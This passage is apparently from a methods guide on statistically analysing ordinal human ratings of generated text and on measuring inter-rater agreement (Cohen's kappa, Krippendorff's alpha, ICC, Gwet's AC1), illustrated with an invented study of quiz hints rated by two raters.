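Few researchers discuss that assumption. *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) reviewed 135 papers from ten years of the field's specialist conferences. Of these, 85 used rating or Likert scales, and 68 of those treated the ratings as interval data. Only three of the 68 gave a reason. The reviewers inferred each paper's position from its statistics, so some researchers may have had reasons they didn't write down.

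Researchers outside text generation also treat the distances between ordinal categories as meaningful. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) examined 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction and found that 319 of 527 tests on ordinal data relied on these distances. Of those 319 tests, 154 were "non-parametric", a type many researchers choose in order to avoid such assumptions. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for example, subtracts one rating from another before it ranks the differences.

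Averages are easy to read because they give one number per system, and if the categories are evenly spaced, they reflect the true differences reasonably well. They also often rank systems in the same order as more careful methods. When Steen and Markert compared five sets of news summaries for coherence, the average Likert scores gave the same order as an ordinal analysis, except that the ordinal analysis could not separate the third and fourth sets.

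A little algebra shows when the spacing can't matter. If low, medium and high score a, b and c, then

average = a + (b − a) × (share at least medium) + (c − b) × (share high).

A system that leads on both the share rated at least medium and the share rated high has the higher average, however the ratings are spaced. In the example, System 1 leads by 50 percentage points on the first share, and System 2 leads by 50 points on the second. System 1 therefore has the higher average if the step up to medium is larger than the step from medium to high, and System 2 has the higher average if it is smaller.

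One system stochastically dominates another if its share of ratings at or above each category is at least as large as the other's, and larger for at least one category. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, recommend checking for dominance before comparing averages or medians. In their made-up survey, 100 Marines and 100 students say how often they feel sad. The students' answers are higher on average, but 30 Marines and only 20 students answer "always", while 40 Marines and 5 students answer "never", so neither group dominates. "Students are sadder" would be a poor description of these results, even if a test found the difference in averages significant.

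### How averages can reverse a preference

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) prove in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that average ratings can favour the system a rater likes less, even when the rater sees the steps of the scale as equally spaced.

1. A text generator is like a lottery, because each request yields one of many possible texts with some probability.
2. A rater attaches a value, or utility, to each text.
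3. The rater prefers the system with the higher average utility. This follows from a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern if the rater's preferences meet certain conditions of consistency.
4. To give a rating, the rater rounds the utility up to a whole number. Everything above 1 and up to 2, for example, becomes a 2.
5. The average rating therefore equals the average utility plus the average amount added by rounding. If rounding adds enough to the worse system, that system gets the higher average rating.

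Suppose Rater A values each of System 1's hints at 1.9, half of System 2's at 1.1, and the other half at 2.1. System 1 has the higher average value, 1.9 to 1.6. After rounding up to whole numbers, System 1's hints all get a 2, while half of System 2's get a 2 and half get a 3, so System 2 has the higher average rating, 2.5 to 2.

Rounding adds less than one point to any rating, so it can reverse a preference only when the average utilities are less than a point apart. Gaps this small are common, since many new systems improve only slightly on old ones. The proof shows that reversals can happen, but not how often.

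The third step is also open to doubt. The theorem requires that mixing the same extra outputs into both systems never changes which one the rater prefers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky object that adding a few offensive texts could make both systems unusable, so the rater would no longer care which was better. Similarly, someone setting a quiz might find two hint-writing systems equally useless if both sometimes gave away the answer.

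Averaging across raters also requires their utilities to be comparable, which is especially hard to achieve without reference texts. One rater may score everything from 0 to 10 on a 100-point scale and another from 90 to 100. For their utilities to be comparable, both would have to agree on the best and worst possible texts and give those texts the same values. Translation researchers can fix the two ends of the scale with a correct and an incorrect reference, but nobody can supply a best possible story to fix the top end.

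The relevance scale in the invented study avoids part of this criticism because Raters A and B check whether statements are true and new, rather than report how much they like a hint. Their ratings can be correct even if neither rater prefers the hints in the higher categories, but an average of those ratings still doesn't measure preference.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also ran an experiment in which 90 online workers judged stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early LLM. Based on earlier research, they expected five results: readers would prefer each larger model's stories to those of the next smaller one, prefer human stories to the smallest model's, and be indifferent between human stories and the largest model's. Average ratings on a five-point scale matched two of the five. In two of the three misses, the larger model had the higher average, by 0.32 and 0.24 points, but the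 difference was not statistically significant. In the third, the largest model's average was 0.39 points higher than the human writers', which was significant only at the 10% level. The experiment shows that average ratings missed expected differences, but offers little evidence that they reversed any.

Their alternative, system-level probabilistic assessment, matched all five expectations. Each worker read five stories from each source and estimated the percentage chance that one source was a better writer than the other. The researchers averaged these estimates and tested whether the result differed from 50%. This method lets each worker decide how much one terrible story should count. But it needs many workers because each gives only one number per comparison, so Raters A and B would supply just two numbers. It also doesn't show how much better one source is than the other.

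### Summaries that need only the order

The simplest alternative to an average is the full distribution, which is the number of hints in each category. These counts are on a ratio scale, so 30 hints are twice as many as 15, even though "high" isn't three times "low". With three categories, the distribution takes up hardly more space than an average.

A researcher who needs a single figure can give the share of hints at or above a chosen category:

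share at or above k = (hints in category k or higher) ÷ (all hints).

The cut-off should depend on how the hints will be used, and the researcher should choose it before seeing the results. A teacher who prints hints unedited needs to know what share is rated high, while a developer with an editor may care about the share rated at least medium. In the example, System 2 does better on the teacher's measure (50% to 0%) and System 1 does better on the developer's (100% to 50%).

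Another summary is the probability that a hint from one system outranks a hint from the other, with ties counting half:

P(System 1 higher) + ½ × P(tie).

To calculate it, the researcher compares each of System 1's 30 hints with each of System 2's, making 900 comparisons. System 1 wins 450 and loses 450, so the result is 0.5. Neither system is more likely to win, but they may not be equally good for every purpose, so the researcher should report the distribution of ratings beside the result.

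It is usually better to compare two hints only when the same rater rated both for the same question, so that a hard question or a severe rater affects both hints. The researcher reports the wins, ties and losses, here 15, 0 and 15. Unlike the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, counting these doesn't require subtracting ratings.

### The cumulative ordinal model

Ordinal regression can account for differences between questions and raters in one analysis. Its most common form, the cumulative model, treats each rating as a sign of a hidden, continuous quality that thresholds divide into categories. A hint is rated low if its quality falls below the lower threshold, medium if it falls between the two, and high if it falls above the upper one. The model estimates the thresholds from the ratings, so the categories don't have to be equally wide.

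For the invented study, the model could be

P(rating is k or lower) = Φ(τₖ − b × s − q − r).

- τₖ (tau) is the threshold between category k and the next one up. Three categories need two thresholds.
- s is 0 for System 1 and 1 for System 2, so b is how much higher System 2's hints are on the hidden scale. This is the number the researcher wants to know.
- q is the effect of the question. It is positive for questions that both systems find easy to write hints for.
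- r is the effect of the rater. It is negative for a severe rater, whose ratings are lower for the same hints.
- Φ (phi) converts a position on the hidden scale into a probability, using the bell-shaped normal distribution.

The probability of a single category is the difference between two of these cumulative probabilities. For medium, it is P(medium or lower) minus P(low).

If the thresholds are −0.67 and 0.67, and q and r are zero for an average question and rater, about 25% of System 1's hints would be rated low, 50% medium and 25% high. A b of 0.5 would shift System 2 along the hidden scale and change all three shares by different amounts, to about 12% low, 45% medium and 43% high.

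Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, and Steen and Markert both extend this model to let raters differ in which system they favour as well as in severity, and to let systems do better on some inputs than on others. In the invented study, the extended model also accounts for the likely similarity between two ratings of the same hint.

Ignoring such effects can produce false positives. Steen and Markert simulated studies of equally good systems, with 100 documents and three judgements per summary. When the same three people judged every summary, standard tests that treated the judgements as independent found a statistically significant difference in about 40% of trials, instead of the intended 5%. A model of the invented study can correct for the difference between Raters A and B, but its results can't be generalized to other raters,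 because two people are too few to show how much raters vary.

With a single b, the model assumes that changing systems moves every hint by the same amount on average, without spreading the hints out or bunching them together. The example with 30 medium hints badly violates this assumption because System 2's hints lie at both ends of the scale. A model with only a shift would show no difference between the systems. Syiem and Velloso describe two ways to relax the assumption. Researchers can let the systems differ in spread, or let the effect differ between thresholds. Syiem and Velloso also advise asking whether a hidden continuous quality is plausible at all. It is more plausible for fluency than for a relevance scale that depends on whether statements are true.

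### What treating ratings as interval data costs

Howcroft and Rieser measured how much statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference, researchers lose when they analyse ordinal ratings with a linear model, which treats them as interval data. They fitted ordinal models to existing ratings of generated text and used the results to simulate studies with realistic thresholds and variation. Each study compared two systems using 50, 100 or 500 items per system and 3 or 10 raters per item. The true difference between systems ranged from a quarter of the average distance between thresholds to the full distance. They ran 100 studies for each combination and analysed the data with both an ordinal and a linear model. Both models accounted for differences between raters and between items.

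The ordinal model always had more power than the linear model, especially when ratings varied widely or the difference between systems was small. With 50 items, it did about as well as the linear model did with 100. Small differences are common in practice. In the existing data, 9 of 12 estimated differences between systems were less than three-quarters of the distance between thresholds.

However, the simulated ratings came from an ordinal model, which gave the ordinal analysis an advantage. Real ratings may not fit either model as well, so the saving of half the items is probably closer to a best case. Another simulation study, *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales*, finds that tests based on averages have advantages over non-parametric alternatives. The two results are compatible because Howcroft and Rieser compared averages with ordinal regression, which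 uses more of the information in the ratings than many non-parametric tests do.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018) show in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* that treating ordinal ratings as interval data can produce false alarms and reversals. These errors can arise when two groups differ in spread. Among articles mentioning "Likert" in three psychology journals, they found that every one that analysed ordinal data had treated it as interval data.

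For example, suppose both systems' hints have an average quality of 0 on the hidden scale, with a standard deviation of 1 for System 1 and 2 for System 2. The thresholds are at −2 and −1, so most hints are coherent.

| | Low | Medium | High | Average with scores of 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 2.3% | 13.6% | 84.1% | 2.82 |
| System 2 | 15.9% | 15.0% | 69.1% | 2.53 |

System 1 has the higher average rating although the hidden averages are equal. The extra quality of System 2's best hints doesn't raise its average rating, since "high" is the top category, but its worst hints fall into the lower categories. If System 2's hidden average were slightly higher, System 1 could still get the higher average rating, which would be a reversal. Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging several ordinal measurements doesn't solve the problem. A cumulative model that assumes equal spreads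 would also give the wrong result here.

This is a false alarm if the researcher wants to compare average hidden quality. But a teacher who uses the hints would see about seven times as many incoherent ones from System 2, which is a real difference and a good reason to choose System 1. The researcher can see this difference in the distribution without assuming anything about a hidden scale.

Changing the analysis doesn't always change the conclusion much. Syiem and Velloso reanalysed a study of four ways to learn a puzzle in virtual reality. The original analysis compared averages and found no significant effect on any of nine measures of workload. A cumulative model gave two significant differences, one in physical demand (p = 0.019) and one in stress (p = 0.037). But the model compares three of the learning methods with the fourth on each measure, which makes 27 comparisons. Even if the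 methods had no effect, one or two of these would be expected to have p < 0.05, so this is weak evidence that the original analysis missed anything.

### Why a total score needs weights

Adding up the ratings for coherence, relevance and leakage raises the spacing problem for each scale, and the researcher must also decide how much each criterion should count. Suppose the researcher scores coherence and relevance from 1 to 3, and reverses leakage so that "none" gets 3 and "full" gets 1. Two hints to the Mercury question then get the same total.

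| Hint | Coherence | Relevance | Leakage, reversed | Total | Total if leakage counts double | Total if relevance counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In French its name is Mercure." | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| "It is the largest planet." | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 8 |

One hint gives the answer away, and the other wrongly points the learner to Jupiter. A simple sum is also a choice of weights, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out, because it treats all the criteria as equally important. The ratings can't show whether giving the answer away is worse than giving a false hint. Someone who knows how the hints will be used has to decide, and the study's report should state the weights and the reason for them.

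Totals are more defensible when all the parts measure the same thing. A Likert scale was originally a set of statements about one attitude, whose scores the researcher added together. Amidei and colleagues found only one paper that used it this way. Williams notes that even with such a scale, adding ordinal ratings doesn't turn them into interval data, because adding them provides no way to tell whether two differences are equal.

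Researchers can sometimes compare systems on several criteria without choosing weights. If System 1 has at least as large a share of hints as System 2 at or above every category on every criterion, with the leakage scale reversed, no weighted total can rank it below System 2. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher et al., 2025) generalizes this idea and can combine ordinal human ratings with automatic scores. In its method, one system beats another only if it does at least as well under every scoring that fits the data, and the result is the set of systems that no other beats.

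They tested it on 50 text openings, each with one human continuation and five generated by an LLM using different methods of selecting words. Two of the researchers rated the texts without knowing their sources. The human continuations stayed on the list, so the study gave no reason to discard them, but it did not show that they were best. Many comparisons end without a winner because the method avoids weights.

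For the invented study, a profile is more useful than a total. The profile gives each system's counts in every category for coherence, relevance and leakage. It lists full leaks first, with the relevance ratings for the remaining hints beside them. Anyone who has to choose a system can write a rule in advance, such as rejecting any system with more than one full leak and then taking the one with more hints rated highly relevant. The rule also reflects a judgement about what matters, but readers can see it and apply a different one to the same counts.

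The profile should also include the number of hints that are good enough on all three criteria at once, because it can't be calculated from the separate counts. If 20 of a system's 30 hints are highly relevant and 20 leak nothing, the number that meet both criteria could be anything from 10 to 20.

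## Measuring agreement between raters

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which different raters put the same items into the same categories. Only about half of the papers that Mei and colleagues examined reported it, and researchers who do report it can choose among measures that give very different figures for the same ratings. In the invented study, Rater A and Rater B rated the answer leakage of all 60 hints as follows.

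| | B: none | B: partial | B: full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: none | 44 | 3 | 0 | 47 |
| A: partial | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| A: full | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 48 | 8 | 4 | 60 |

Researchers call this a confusion table. The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the hints that both raters put in the same category. Percent agreement is the share of items on that diagonal:

(44 + 4 + 3) ÷ 60 = 51 ÷ 60 = 85%.

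In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) calls percent agreement a useful baseline but warns that it can overestimate reliability. Each rater marked about four in five hints "none", so two people using that label equally often would agree on many hints even without reading them.

### Correcting for chance

A chance-corrected coefficient subtracts the agreement expected if raters assigned categories at random. The best known is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960:

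κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the expected agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. For leakage, the calculation has three steps.

1. Rater A chose "none" for 47 of the 60 hints and Rater B for 48. If their choices had nothing to do with the hints, both would choose "none" for 47/60 × 48/60 = 62.7% of them.
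2. The same multiplication gives 2.0% for "partial" and 0.4% for "full". Expected agreement is the sum, 65.1%.
3. Kappa is (0.850 − 0.651) ÷ (1 − 0.651) = 0.57.

The two raters agreed on 51 of the 60 hints. Chance alone would produce about 39 matches, so reading the hints could add at most 21 more. It added 12, or 57% of the possible gain. Fleiss' kappa extends this measure to more than two raters.

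*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) notes that chance agreement isn't observed directly but calculated from an assumption about how raters would assign the categories. Cohen assumed that each rater would use each category as often as they did in the actual ratings. If all three categories are equally likely instead, expected agreement is one third and the coefficient for leakage rises to 0.78. This version is called Bennett's S, Brennan and Prediger's kappa or Randolph's kappa, and PABAK when there are two categories.

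In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) give a reason to use the actual totals. Unsure raters may favour one category, such as the middle of a five-point scale, which would make their agreement on it weak evidence that they judged the items alike.

A kappa from 60 hints is also imprecise. A rough standard error is

√(Pₒ × (1 − Pₒ) ÷ n) ÷ (1 − Pₑ) = 0.046 ÷ 0.349 = 0.13,

and going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of 0.31 to 0.83. A researcher can also get an interval by bootstrapping, as *Whose Safety?* (2026) does with 2,000 resamples. For the hints, a computer would repeatedly draw 60 from the original 60, allowing repeats, and recalculate kappa each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

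### Counting near misses

Kappa counts a disagreement between "none" and "partial" the same as one between "none" and "full". Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. On a three-category scale, ratings one step apart get half the credit of a match with linear weights and three quarters with quadratic weights. Ratings two steps apart get no credit with either.

| | Observed credit | Expected credit | Weighted kappa |
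|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | (51 + 9 × 0.5) ÷ 60 = 0.925 | 0.773 | 0.67 |
| Quadratic | (51 + 9 × 0.75) ÷ 60 = 0.963 | 0.834 | 0.77 |

No hint received the worst kind of disagreement, "none" from one rater and "full" from the other, though chance would have produced about six such hints. The more heavily the weights penalize these extreme cases, the higher the raters' agreement score, even though they haven't agreed more often than before.

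Choosing the weights therefore means judging which disagreements matter. Both schemes treat the steps between categories as equal, but a teacher who cares mainly about full leaks might want to penalise disagreements between "partial" and "full" more heavily.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits studies in which each person rates only some of the items. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between categories. If all disagreements count equally, alpha for leakage is 0.57. James describes this version as equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two raters with complete data, but the two can differ slightly because alpha pools both raters' totals.

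Ordinal alpha calculates the distance between two categories by adding half the ratings in each of them to all the ratings in any categories between them. "None" and "partial" are 95/2 + 17/2 = 56 apart, while "partial" and "full" are 17/2 + 8/2 = 12.5 apart. The resulting alpha is 0.69. Ordinal alpha doesn't assume equal steps, but the size of each step depends on how many ratings each category happened to receive.

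The intraclass correlation (ICC) divides up the variation in numerical ratings:

ICC = variance between items ÷ (variance between items + variance between raters + leftover variance).

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) shows how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the hints. With none, partial and full coded as 0, 1 and 2, it is 0.78, close to the quadratic-weighted kappa, which also assumes equal steps between categories. James lists six variants of the ICC. The 0.78 is ICC(2,1), which treats the raters as a sample from a larger population and measures the reliability of a single rater's ratings. ICC(2,k) measures the reliability of the average of all the raters' ratings and is 0.87 here. Reporting 0.87 is fair only if the study's conclusions rest on the averaged ratings.

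### Agreement is neither correlation nor correctness

Suppose Rater B rates half of the 60 hints low on relevance and half medium, while Rater A rates every hint one category higher. Their ratings have a correlation of 1 but 0% agreement. ICC(3,1), which ignores constant differences between raters, is also 1, but ICC(2,1), which counts them, is 0.34.

Correlation may be enough for comparing System 1 with System 2, because a constant difference between raters affects both systems equally. It isn't enough for determining how many hints are usable, because Rater A would reject none as low and Rater B would reject 30.

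Two raters can also agree and both be wrong. One of the Mercury hints might say "It has the hottest surface of any planet." Venus is hotter, but many people would expect the planet closest to the Sun to be the hottest. If both raters assume this and don't check, they will both rate the hint high on relevance, and the mistake will raise their agreement. Elangovan and colleagues note that agreement measures were not designed to detect errors that raters make consistently. James adds that oversimplified or biased guidelines can also produce high agreement.

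A similar problem arises when researchers use agreement to check an LLM judge. Elangovan and colleagues examined a dataset in which five people had judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between their majority label and Claude 3 Sonnet's, so the model seemed as reliable as a person. On the 58% of pairs where all five people agreed, alpha between the people and the model was 0.83. The model therefore made mistakes on pairs that people found clear, which couldn't be seen from the overall alpha. The people's own alpha on these pairs was 1.00, but comparing the two figures isn't quite fair, because choosing unanimous pairs guarantees an alpha of 1.00 among the people. A researcher with an LLM judge for leakage could likewise check it separately on the 51 hints where Raters A and B agreed and the nine where they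 didn't.

### When nearly every item gets the same rating

On coherence, both raters put 56 of the 60 hints in the top category. Rater A rated two of the others medium and Rater B rated them high, and for the last two it was the other way round. This is a ceiling effect, in which nearly all items land in the best category. Agreement is 56/60, or 93%, but kappa is slightly below zero:

Pₑ = (58/60)² + (2/60)² = 0.936

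κ = (0.933 − 0.936) ÷ (1 − 0.936) = −0.03.

Feinstein and Cicchetti described this paradox in *High Agreement but Low Kappa* (1990). When one category dominates, the agreement expected by chance is close to 100%, which leaves almost no room to improve on it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example in which two graders judge 100 outputs. They agree to pass 85, agree to fail 5, and disagree on 10. Agreement is 90% and kappa is 0.44. If they had instead agreed to pass 45 and fail 45, agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80.

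Kappa for coherence is negative because Raters A and B each found two flawed hints, with none in common. Because they found so few, a single match would change kappa a lot. It would be 0.48 if they had found one flawed hint in common and 1 if they had found the same two. There were too few incoherent hints to tell from these ratings whether the raters are bad at spotting them.

Feinstein and Cicchetti described a second oddity, which is that kappa can rise when raters differ more in how often they use each rating. If all four medium ratings had come from Rater A, agreement would still be 93%, but kappa would rise to exactly 0, even though Rater A would have found four flawed hints and the other rater none.

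Gwet's AC1, by the statistician Kilem Gwet, has the same form as kappa but a different expected agreement:

Pₑ = sum of πₖ × (1 − πₖ) ÷ (K − 1),

where πₖ is the share of all ratings in category k and K is the number of categories. Gwet assumed that raters guess only on some items and used the spread of the ratings to estimate how often. If the categories are equally common, expected agreement is 1/K, its highest possible value. With two categories that is 0.5, the limit given in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*. As one category comes to dominate, expected agreement falls towards zero, while in kappa it rises towards one.

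| | Share of ratings in each category | Expected agreement | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 79.2%, 14.2%, 6.7% | 0.174 | 0.82 |
| Coherence | 96.7%, 3.3%, 0% | 0.032 | 0.93 |

The argument for AC1 is that most of the hints probably are coherent, so raters who agree about them deserve credit. *Multi-Label Agreement* also cites simulations with several raters and two categories in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. AC2 extends AC1 to ordinal scales by giving partial credit when ratings are close, and *PrivDev* (2026) uses it with quadratic weights.

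However, AC1 can be high even when raters hardly distinguish between items. Suppose Rater B had marked all 60 hints high without reading them, while Rater A had marked 58 high and two medium. Agreement would be 97%, kappa would be 0 and AC1 would be 0.97, which is higher than it was when both raters read every hint. The formula for AC1 assumes that raters who give nearly uniform ratings are rarely guessing, but a rater who doesn't read the items can also give uniform ratings.

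In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa fell to 0.000 on some subsets because one annotator had chosen the dominant label every time. The paper cites its high AC1 and percent agreement as evidence of strong reliability. The ratings may be reliable, since most items may have deserved that label, but an annotator who had stopped paying attention could have produced the same figures.

AC1 also corrects for very little when ratings are this uneven. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), where most of the quality checks ended in "acceptable", reports an AC1 of 0.947 for 95% agreement and 0.885 for 90%, so AC1 adds almost nothing to the percentages. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites a further objection by Vach and Gerke, that AC1 measures something different from kappa, so replacing kappa with it doesn't fix kappa's problems.

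If both raters put every item in the same category, kappa is zero divided by zero and therefore undefined, as Jarmak notes. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which its raters agreed about all 14 models. With complete agreement, kappa is either 1 or undefined, so the 0.00 presumably stands for an undefined value.

Agreement for each category is easier to interpret than either coefficient. To calculate it, the researcher doubles the number of items that both raters put in the category and divides by the total number of times they used it. For coherence, the result is 97% for "high" and 0% for "medium". For leakage, it is 93% for "none", 47% for "partial" and 75% for "full". To find out whether the raters can recognise incoherence, the researcher would have to give them more incoherent hints, for example by planting contradictions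 in a separate batch.

### How the choice of measure changes the result

All of the following figures describe the same 60 pairs of leakage ratings.

| Measure | What it shows | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Exact agreement beyond chance, given each rater's totals | 0.57 |
| Kappa, linear weights | The same, with half credit for near misses | 0.67 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | How far disagreement falls below the level expected by chance | 0.69 |
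| Kappa, quadratic weights | Agreement beyond chance, with three-quarters credit for near misses | 0.77 |
| ICC(2,1) | Share of the variation that comes from the hints | 0.78 |
| AC1 | Exact agreement beyond chance, if raters guess only on some items | 0.82 |
| Percent agreement | How often the raters chose the same category | 0.85 |
| AC2, linear weights | AC1 with half credit for near misses | 0.89 |
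| AC2, quadratic weights | AC1 with three-quarters credit for near misses | 0.94 |
| Agreement within one category | How often the raters were at most one step apart | 1.00 |

A researcher who picks a measure after seeing the results can report almost any level of agreement from "moderate" to "perfect". Recent papers generally give a reason for their choice, often a good one, but the choice nearly always raises the reported agreement.

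In *Narrative-UFET*, Gupta, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) had a different pair of people rate each of two sets of generated stories on six criteria. They measured agreement with AC2 because every rater gave mostly scores of 3 or higher out of 5. AC2 ranged from 0.45 to 0.89, with the lowest value for creativity in one set. They attribute this to creativity being subjective, but the other pair reached 0.74 on the same criterion. The two raters with the lower agreement had average scores of 4.57 and 3.56, so one may have been stricter, and AC2 alone can't distinguish that from disagreement about particular stories.

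Some papers count near-matches as agreement. In *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (Ma and Miyao, 2026), three native speakers rated generated sentences from 1 to 5. Because scores clustered at the top, Ma and Miyao considered Fleiss' kappa inapplicable and reported how often two raters came within one point of each other, which averaged 98.2%. For grammar, the mean was 4.63 and the standard deviation 0.49, about what would result if 63% of the scores were 5 and the rest 4. Two raters choosing randomly between 4 and 5 would always be within one point. These results show that the raters almost never thought the sentences were bad, which was the main thing the check had to establish, but not that they could tell a better sentence from a worse one.

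In *DIYHealth Suite* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five clinical experts ranked six answers to each question. Two ranks counted as agreeing if they were at most one place apart, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.645 and 0.808 for pairs of experts. The description omits how the expected agreement was adjusted for this wider definition, which can change kappa substantially. Two random ranks from 1 to 6 match exactly 17% of the time but are within one place 44% of the time. If two experts were within one place on 80% of the answers, kappa would be 0.64 with the right correction, which uses the 44% figure, and 0.76 with the correction for exact matches.

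Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, replaced kappa with an index that compares the variance of the ratings with the largest variance the scale allows. Two annotators rated each of 8,617 texts on four five-point scales, and the index was 0.84 overall. In its simplest form, the index for two raters is

1 − (difference between the ratings ÷ 4)²,

so ratings of 4 and 5 score 0.94. The average rating was 4.33. Two people choosing between 4 and 5 by tossing a coin would get about 0.97, so 0.84 is less impressive than it sounds. Like agreement within one point, the index compares raters with the worst possible disagreement, which hardly ever happens when most texts are good.

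Readers can judge the choice of agreement statistic when a paper reports several. *MedSkillAudit* (2026) reports that two experts gave the same rank to 37.3% of 75 software skills for medical research and came within one rank of each other on 74.7%. Linear-weighted kappa was 0.27 and ICC(2,1) was 0.30. The 74.7% alone would have made agreement look much stronger. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) gives AC2 in its main text and weighted kappas in an appendix, where it acknowledges that the kappas paint "a substantially different picture".

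### Labels and cut-offs

Many papers describe the coefficient with a word. The usual labels come from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Landis and Koch, who called a kappa of 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, they acknowledged that these divisions were arbitrary but thought them useful as a guide. Other authors use different cutoffs. *A Digital Game Maturity Model (DGMM)* (2017) uses a standard in which anything below 0.44 is poor and anything above 0.78 is excellent, so a kappa of 0.42 would be poor by that standard but moderate by Landis and Koch's.

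The rule that agreement should reach 0.80 comes from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts in the social sciences. Klaus Krippendorff's textbook advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80. Jean Carletta helped bring this standard into computational linguistics in 1996. The 0.80 threshold is a sensible default for researchers who will treat the codes as facts in later analysis, but it has no special mathematical basis.

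A cut-off for one coefficient doesn't transfer to another. The leakage ratings fail the 0.80 rule with kappa (0.57) but pass it with AC1 (0.82). *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of medical scans, nonetheless applies 0.80 to both coefficients. *AnyGroundBench* uses Landis and Koch's labels to describe its AC1 values, and *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) uses them for Brennan and Prediger's kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values can't be compared and that the Landis and Koch labels are inappropriate for AC1.

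A kappa cut-off also does not transfer between tasks, because kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on the raters. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.34 for its simplest questions, at 75% agreement, and attributes the low value to 72.5% of the answers being "False". This imbalance explains only part of the low value, because the experts disagreed about a quarter of the answers. If the answers had been evenly divided between true and false, 75% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.50, still well below the 0.74 for one of the harder sets of questions.

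The 95% interval for leakage, 0.31 to 0.83, runs from "fair" to "almost perfect", so no single label clearly applies. James cites a proposal to replace universal cut-offs with benchmarks based on repeating the rating process. A simpler test for the invented study is to compare System 1 with System 2 twice, once using only Rater A's ratings and once using only Rater B's. If the two comparisons favour different systems, the agreement was too low for comparing the systems, whatever its label.

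### What disagreement means

Amidei, Piwek and Willis argue in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (2018) that low agreement does not necessarily mean that the definitions are poor or that the raters need more training, although many researchers treat it that way. In their experiments with computer-generated questions, raters disagreed in ways that no guidelines could prevent, because people interpret language differently. They warn that pushing for higher agreement could reward systems for producing text that is less like human language. For example, a very literal question may get consistent ratings because it leaves nothing to interpret.

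Elangovan and colleagues similarly argue that people can reasonably differ on matters of perception, such as how readable a text is, but much less about whether one sentence follows from another. Reasonable differences lower a coefficient such as alpha just as mistakes do, so it can fall below the usual minimum even when every rater has done the job properly.

The claim that raters disagree because a criterion is subjective can be used to excuse any bad result. Raters who misunderstand the instructions also give varied ratings, and calling a criterion subjective doesn't show that its definition was clear. The two explanations lead to different actions, and a researcher can usually find evidence for one or the other.

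The confusion table shows where the raters disagree. If Rater A almost always chose the more severe category when they disagreed, the cause would probably be a difference in strictness. In the leakage table, neither rater is consistently stricter, and seven of the nine disagreements are between "none" and "partial", which suggests that the boundary between those two categories is unclear. Disagreements scattered across the whole table would suggest that the raters were careless or understood the criterion in unrelated ways.

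Raters' comments can reveal a gap in a scale's definitions, as they did in the pilot of the relevance scale. Suppose one of the seven hints is "Its name has seven letters". Rater A calls it "partial" because it "helps you guess the name", while Rater B calls it "none" because it "gives no letters". Adding a sentence about the length of a name to the definition would resolve the disagreement.

Raters may also disagree about coherence because they read the same text differently. For the hint "It has no moons, and old thermometers contained it", Rater A chose "high" and wrote "nice pun on planet and metal". Rater B chose "medium" and wrote "had to work out what 'it' was". Both followed the definition, which depends on whether the reader has to guess at a connection, but only Rater B had to. A new rule could make them agree, but only by choosing one rater's reading over the other's. Learners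 will differ in the same way, so the researcher loses information by removing the difference.

A second pilot with the revised definition tests the explanation. If the raters now agree about hints that mention the length of a name, the old wording caused the disagreement. If they still disagree about puns, and their comments fit the definition, they probably do judge puns differently. The researcher should then report how many raters chose each category, as James recommends for subjective tasks, and recruit more raters, since two are too few to show how common each reading is.

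*Exposía* (2026), a study of feedback on student writing, considered whether alpha was low despite high percent agreement because one category dominated, groups of raters applied different standards, or the scoring guide or training was unclear.

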